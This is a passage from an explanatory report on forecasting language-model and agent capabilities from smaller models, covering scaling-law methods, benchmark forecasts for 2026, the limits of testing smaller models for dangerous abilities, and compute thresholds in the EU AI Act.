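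where *b* is roughly the score from guessing, *a* is the rise from there to the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise.

The forecasts were within 2 points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and about 4 points off on average across all eight. That is impressive given that the two large models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small one. But the scoring method made forecasting easier. The researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, a measure that shows progress even in small models. When a model has to pick a letter instead, the ability appears only at several billion parameters, and none of the 16 small models was that large. The researchers also added an artificial data point, perfect accuracy at zero loss, because the curve could otherwise be very inaccurate when the small models did poorly.

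Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore predicted accuracy *Q* directly from training compute *C*, with

−ln(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^*α*.

They fitted this to their smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, though it was 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On their data, the direct method was more accurate than the two-stage method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they skipped the step of predicting the loss. But they extrapolated much further and used a different formula, so the two results don't settle which method is better in general.

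Krajewski and colleagues also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, and is much less help in predicting when it will appear.

### Why low scores say little about the midpoint

Suppose that a developer tests 1B, 2B and 4B models on 500 tasks, and they complete 1, 2 and 5 of them. The developer wants to know what size would complete half. If success follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, its log-odds rise by the same amount at every doubling of model size. Here are two such curves:

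| | 1B | 2B | 4B | Size for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1 | 2 | 5 | unknown |
| Expected if log-odds rise by 0.5 per doubling | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | about 3,100B |
| Expected if log-odds rise by 1.2 per doubling | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 | about 52B |

Both curves fit the results about equally well, but their midpoints differ by a factor of 60, so the developer could reasonably either plan a 52B model or give up on the idea.

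The ceiling adds more uncertainty. Far below the midpoint *m*, the curve is close to

success = *a* × e^(*k*(*x* − *m*)),

where *x* is the number of doublings in size and *a* is the ceiling. Halving *a* and moving *m* earlier by ln(2)/*k* leaves this unchanged, so low scores can't show whether half of the tasks are impossible for any model, perhaps because of a broken test.

Testing one larger model would easily distinguish the two curves. At 16B, the slow curve predicts 11 completed tasks and the steep one predicts 57, so a single run of the test would be enough. Forecasts improve quickly once a family has a model on the rising part of the curve, but by then the developer has already built much of the capability it was trying to forecast.

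### Learning from other developers' models

Few developers train models of enough different sizes to fit a good curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that others had already released. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

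Scores on most of the tests rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the weighted averages of the scores that best capture the differences between models. The first average, which works as a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mostly reflect reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

The method then assumes that, within a family, each ability score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gain more from the same compute than others. It also assumes that, across all families, the log-odds of success on a harder task rise linearly with a weighted sum of the ability scores. The method can therefore fit one curve to all 77 models, even if some were trained much better than others.

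Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve on weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. On four tasks known for sudden jumps, predictions based on ability scores were much more accurate than those based on training compute. The typical error for two-digit multiplication was about 10 points with ability scores and 35 with compute, and for unscrambling words it was 6 and 11. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well.

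They used the same approach for agents. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, they left out GPT-4 and Claude 2 and predicted their scores from weaker models, with a typical error of about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, the prediction for GPT-4 was about 6 points off. These are good results, but they come from only three predictions about two models. Both models also scored below 50%, so we don't know whether the curve would have the right shape at higher scores.

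Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE: A Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation* (unrelated to the review of agent teams also called PACE), selected individual questions instead of averaging whole tests. Their method starts with about 60,000 questions that need no agent and picks a few hundred or fewer whose results best track an agent benchmark. Across 14 models and four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the average error was below 4 points, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. Each prediction was for a model left out of the fitting, but for most of these models, the fitting would still have included both weaker and stronger ones. That is easier than predicting a model stronger than any used in the fitting.

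Both methods need the new model's scores on ordinary tests, so they can be used only after the model is built. To forecast how well an unbuilt model will do as an agent, a developer has to extrapolate its ability scores from smaller models in the same family and then predict agent success from those scores, which brings back the two-stage problem.

### The forecasts for 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Arena ratings of the best models by release date, then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score. This method does not require a model's size or compute, which the leading companies no longer publish. It predicts when an ability will appear, but not the model size at which it will appear.

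The researchers chose the method after testing six on older data. Predicting a rating from the release date, and then a score from the rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 19.7 when training compute replaced the date. The release date probably did better because it reflects improvements in training as well as growth in compute. Some of these tests covered periods as short as two months, so they provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

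The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity exercises in Cybench, and RE-Bench, in which agents do machine-learning research and a score of 1 matches human experts. The simple harness had only basic tools, and the best harnesses were those that scored highest on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best harness | Date for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
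| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best harness, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

On SWE-bench Verified, the result fell between the two forecasts. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the higher forecast for January. The lower forecast looks far too cautious, since Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model from February 2026, scores 72.4%, and Gemma 4 26B A4B scores 52.0%. Better harnesses are part of the reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the forecasters' own harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The forecasters also warned that they had left out gains from longer reasoning,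 which turned out to be large.

The interval for the RE-Bench forecast spans almost eight years, so hardly any outcome would contradict it. METR's latest 50% time horizons, of up to 27 hours, suggest that the forecast of December 2026 for expert-level research engineering wasn't far too early, but they measure something different from RE-Bench scores.

### The best score at a given amount of compute

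A company choosing a compute budget may care more about the best score that good training could achieve than about the average model's score. Zhang and colleagues estimated this capability boundary by fitting a curve to about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, and 98% of models should score below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

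To see whether the boundary moves, they fitted it to one period and measured what share of models from the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were MATH, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, and to a lesser extent IFEval.

That check mostly catches a boundary that is too low. A boundary set much too high would still pass, because every new model would fall below it and 100% is within 2 points of 98%. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which also penalises a boundary for being too high. By that measure, the S-shaped curve's error on later models was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing compute improves the forecast only moderately.

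The drift in mathematics looks much larger when the number of parameters is fixed instead of the compute. The estimated best attainable score for a 13B model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from extra training compute, because developers usually train recent 13B models on far more text than early ones. Among the newest models, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at low compute. The number of parameters needed to reach a threshold can therefore fall quickly even where the compute needed is fairly stable.

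None of the six benchmarks tests agentic tasks. Agent scores have risen about as fast as mathematics scores between model generations of similar size, so the boundary for agentic tasks probably drifts too, but nobody has measured it in this way.

### Detecting tiny success rates

If a model fails all 500 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. More attempts can show whether a small model is improving within that range. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept sampling answers to each question until one or two passed. They estimated the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts it took to get *r* passes. With a limit of around 100,000 attempts, they could detect rates near 0.001%.

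They trained models from 30M to 2.4B parameters and found that the small ones, which would normally score zero, improved steadily with size. If the loss on every token of a correct answer falls at the same rate as the model grows, the chance of producing the whole answer is

success = e^(−*c* / *N*^*α*),

where *c* and *α* are constants. This is the formula that Krajewski and colleagues later used, with parameters in place of compute. Fitted to the smaller models, it predicted the 2.4B model's score on HumanEval to within 0.05%.

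On some other tasks, success rose faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from the smallest models would be too low. If the ability is harmful, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small differences it relies on.

Cost is a bigger problem for agents. In Tessl's tests, one run of the 30B Nemotron model cost about 4 cents, so 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost 4,000 dollars. Long tasks can require too many attempts to be practical. A model that makes errors on 8% of steps and never recovers would need about 17 million attempts to complete a 200-step task once. A larger model that makes errors on 0.5% of steps would complete it 37% of the time.

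### Fine-tuning small models to see what comes next

Training small models on a task can also reveal an ability early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, saved copies of a 3B model throughout its training, then trained each copy further on examples of a task it couldn't yet do. Copies that had only been guessing began to succeed when given enough examples, and those with lower training loss needed fewer.

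The researchers used this pattern to forecast the loss at which an ordinary model would start to succeed without extra training. They fitted a curve to the loss at which success begins for each number of examples, then extended it down to the handful that a prompt usually contains. They checked the forecasts against 7B and 13B models, and all four were within 0.1 of the true loss.

To test how far ahead this works, the researchers removed the most trained copies and repeated the forecast. On MMLU and GSM8K, it still worked when the remaining copies had used no more than about a quarter of the compute that the ability needed. On two other tests, it needed copies trained with about half. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to model size, four times the compute doubles the model's size, so the forecast reaches about as far as the next model in a typical family. For abilities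 that smaller models already show, OpenAI had reported predictions across a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

Snell and colleagues also predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325B parameters, with a range from 250B to 500B. The largest Llama 2 model, at 70B, solved only 0.16% of the problems. Nobody has been able to check the forecast because Meta never built a Llama 2 model that large.

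The method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The researchers point out that extra training on a limited set of examples often fails to improve such broad abilities.

### Testing an agent's skill before post-training

Many models look useless as agents before post-training because they haven't learned to write tool calls. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the base model on a single step from a strong agent's successful run on a software task. The researchers rerun the tests after every edit to find the decisive step, the first one after which all the tests pass. In the leap-year example from the beginning of this report, that would be the repair of the second function. The base model reads everything up to that point, and the researchers measure how much probability it gives to the successful edit. They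 also ask it to pick that edit out of four options, and to write its own.

Researchers compared measurements of ten base models with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The probability measure, calculated using runs from a different benchmark, DeepSWE, ranked the models in almost the same order as those scores, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). The base models' HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.39, which with only ten models is consistent with no relationship.

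Two years earlier, HumanEval had been among the most useful tests in Ruan's forecasts of agent scores. Those forecasts used finished models and covered a much wider range of ability, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that a test can stop being a useful predictor once most models do well on it.

Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same training to check that the rankings didn't just reflect different developers' post-training. The models then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, in the order the measures had predicted. Three models are too few to show how precise the measures are, and a developer can't tell from a ranking what score an unbuilt model will get.

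Base models don't always score near zero as agents. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six base models with a method designed for them, and all six completed some tasks. Their exact ranking changed with the harness and the benchmark.

The same idea can show when more pre-training has stopped helping. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), the developers saved a copy of a small model every 50,000 training steps and gave each copy the same post-training. A formula based on tests of the base model, fitted to copies from the first 500,000 steps, tracked the later copies' scores on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. This is closer to a real forecast because the later scores weren't used in the fitting, but it covers only one model design.

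### How often the predictions fail

Published successes may make prediction look more reliable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores followed a simple trend with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, varied wildly or showed no trend.

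Small changes to an experiment could also change its result. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. In one comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure underestimates what forecasters can predict, because the study counted S-shaped rises as failures. A two-stage method is designed to fit such rises, but it can do so only if some of the small models' scores have already started to improve.

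Predicting a larger model's score on a multiple-choice test takes more than a forecast of the right answer's probability, because the wrong options can also become more probable as models grow. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) suggests predicting the wrong options' probabilities as well.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the paper behind the 39% figure, offers a more hopeful explanation for some of the failures. It found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, the loss followed no visible trend. A trend appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive, and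 the share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 8% at 4M parameters to 28% at 134M.

An irregular curve may therefore result from poor tuning of the small models. But this study is about loss, not task success, and its largest model had 268M parameters. The researchers also found that extrapolating the loss still magnifies small errors, and they recommend small experiments more for comparing designs than for predicting exact numbers.

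### What a safety test on a smaller model can miss

Companies and governments want to know whether a planned model will be able to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. They can test a smaller model from the same family earlier and more cheaply. But if the smaller model fails, that is only weak evidence that the planned one will fail too, because a small model can score zero on a long task that the next size up completes fairly often.

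Testers could make such a test more sensitive by borrowing from the forecasting methods. They could give the small model extra training on the task, as Snell and colleagues did, or start it partway through a successful run, as Yu and colleagues did. They could also measure step accuracy, which can improve even when a model never completes the whole task. These changes give an earlier warning, but none of them shows that the larger model will be safe.

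The smaller model also needs to be tested with the post-training, tools and running time that the larger one will have. If the developer adds a better harness after the test, the result no longer applies, even to the model that was tested.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for ability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A developer can estimate the total before training starts.

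A fixed compute cutoff misses abilities that later appear in models trained with less compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a 13B model would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 128 trillion tokens, about 26 times as many as the 13B model in Bhagia's study. Yet the best 13B models went from solving almost none of the hardest MATH problems to solving nearly all. If harmful abilities spread the same way, models far below the cutoff could acquire them.

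Mixture-of-experts models are further below the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations than their size suggests, because the compute estimate counts only active parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would need to be trained on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach it, although the model performs about as well as a dense model of 11B to 24B on several tests.

How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date depends on the ability it covers. On tests of knowledge, the best score at a given amount of compute has been fairly stable, so a threshold should stay accurate for longer. In mathematics that score has changed, and it has probably changed for agentic tasks too. If better training cut the compute needed for a dangerous skill to a third every year, a correctly set threshold would be nine times too high after two years.

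The Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold as technology improves, and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. To use the second power well, regulators would need evidence of what a model can do, so they would have to test some models below the threshold.
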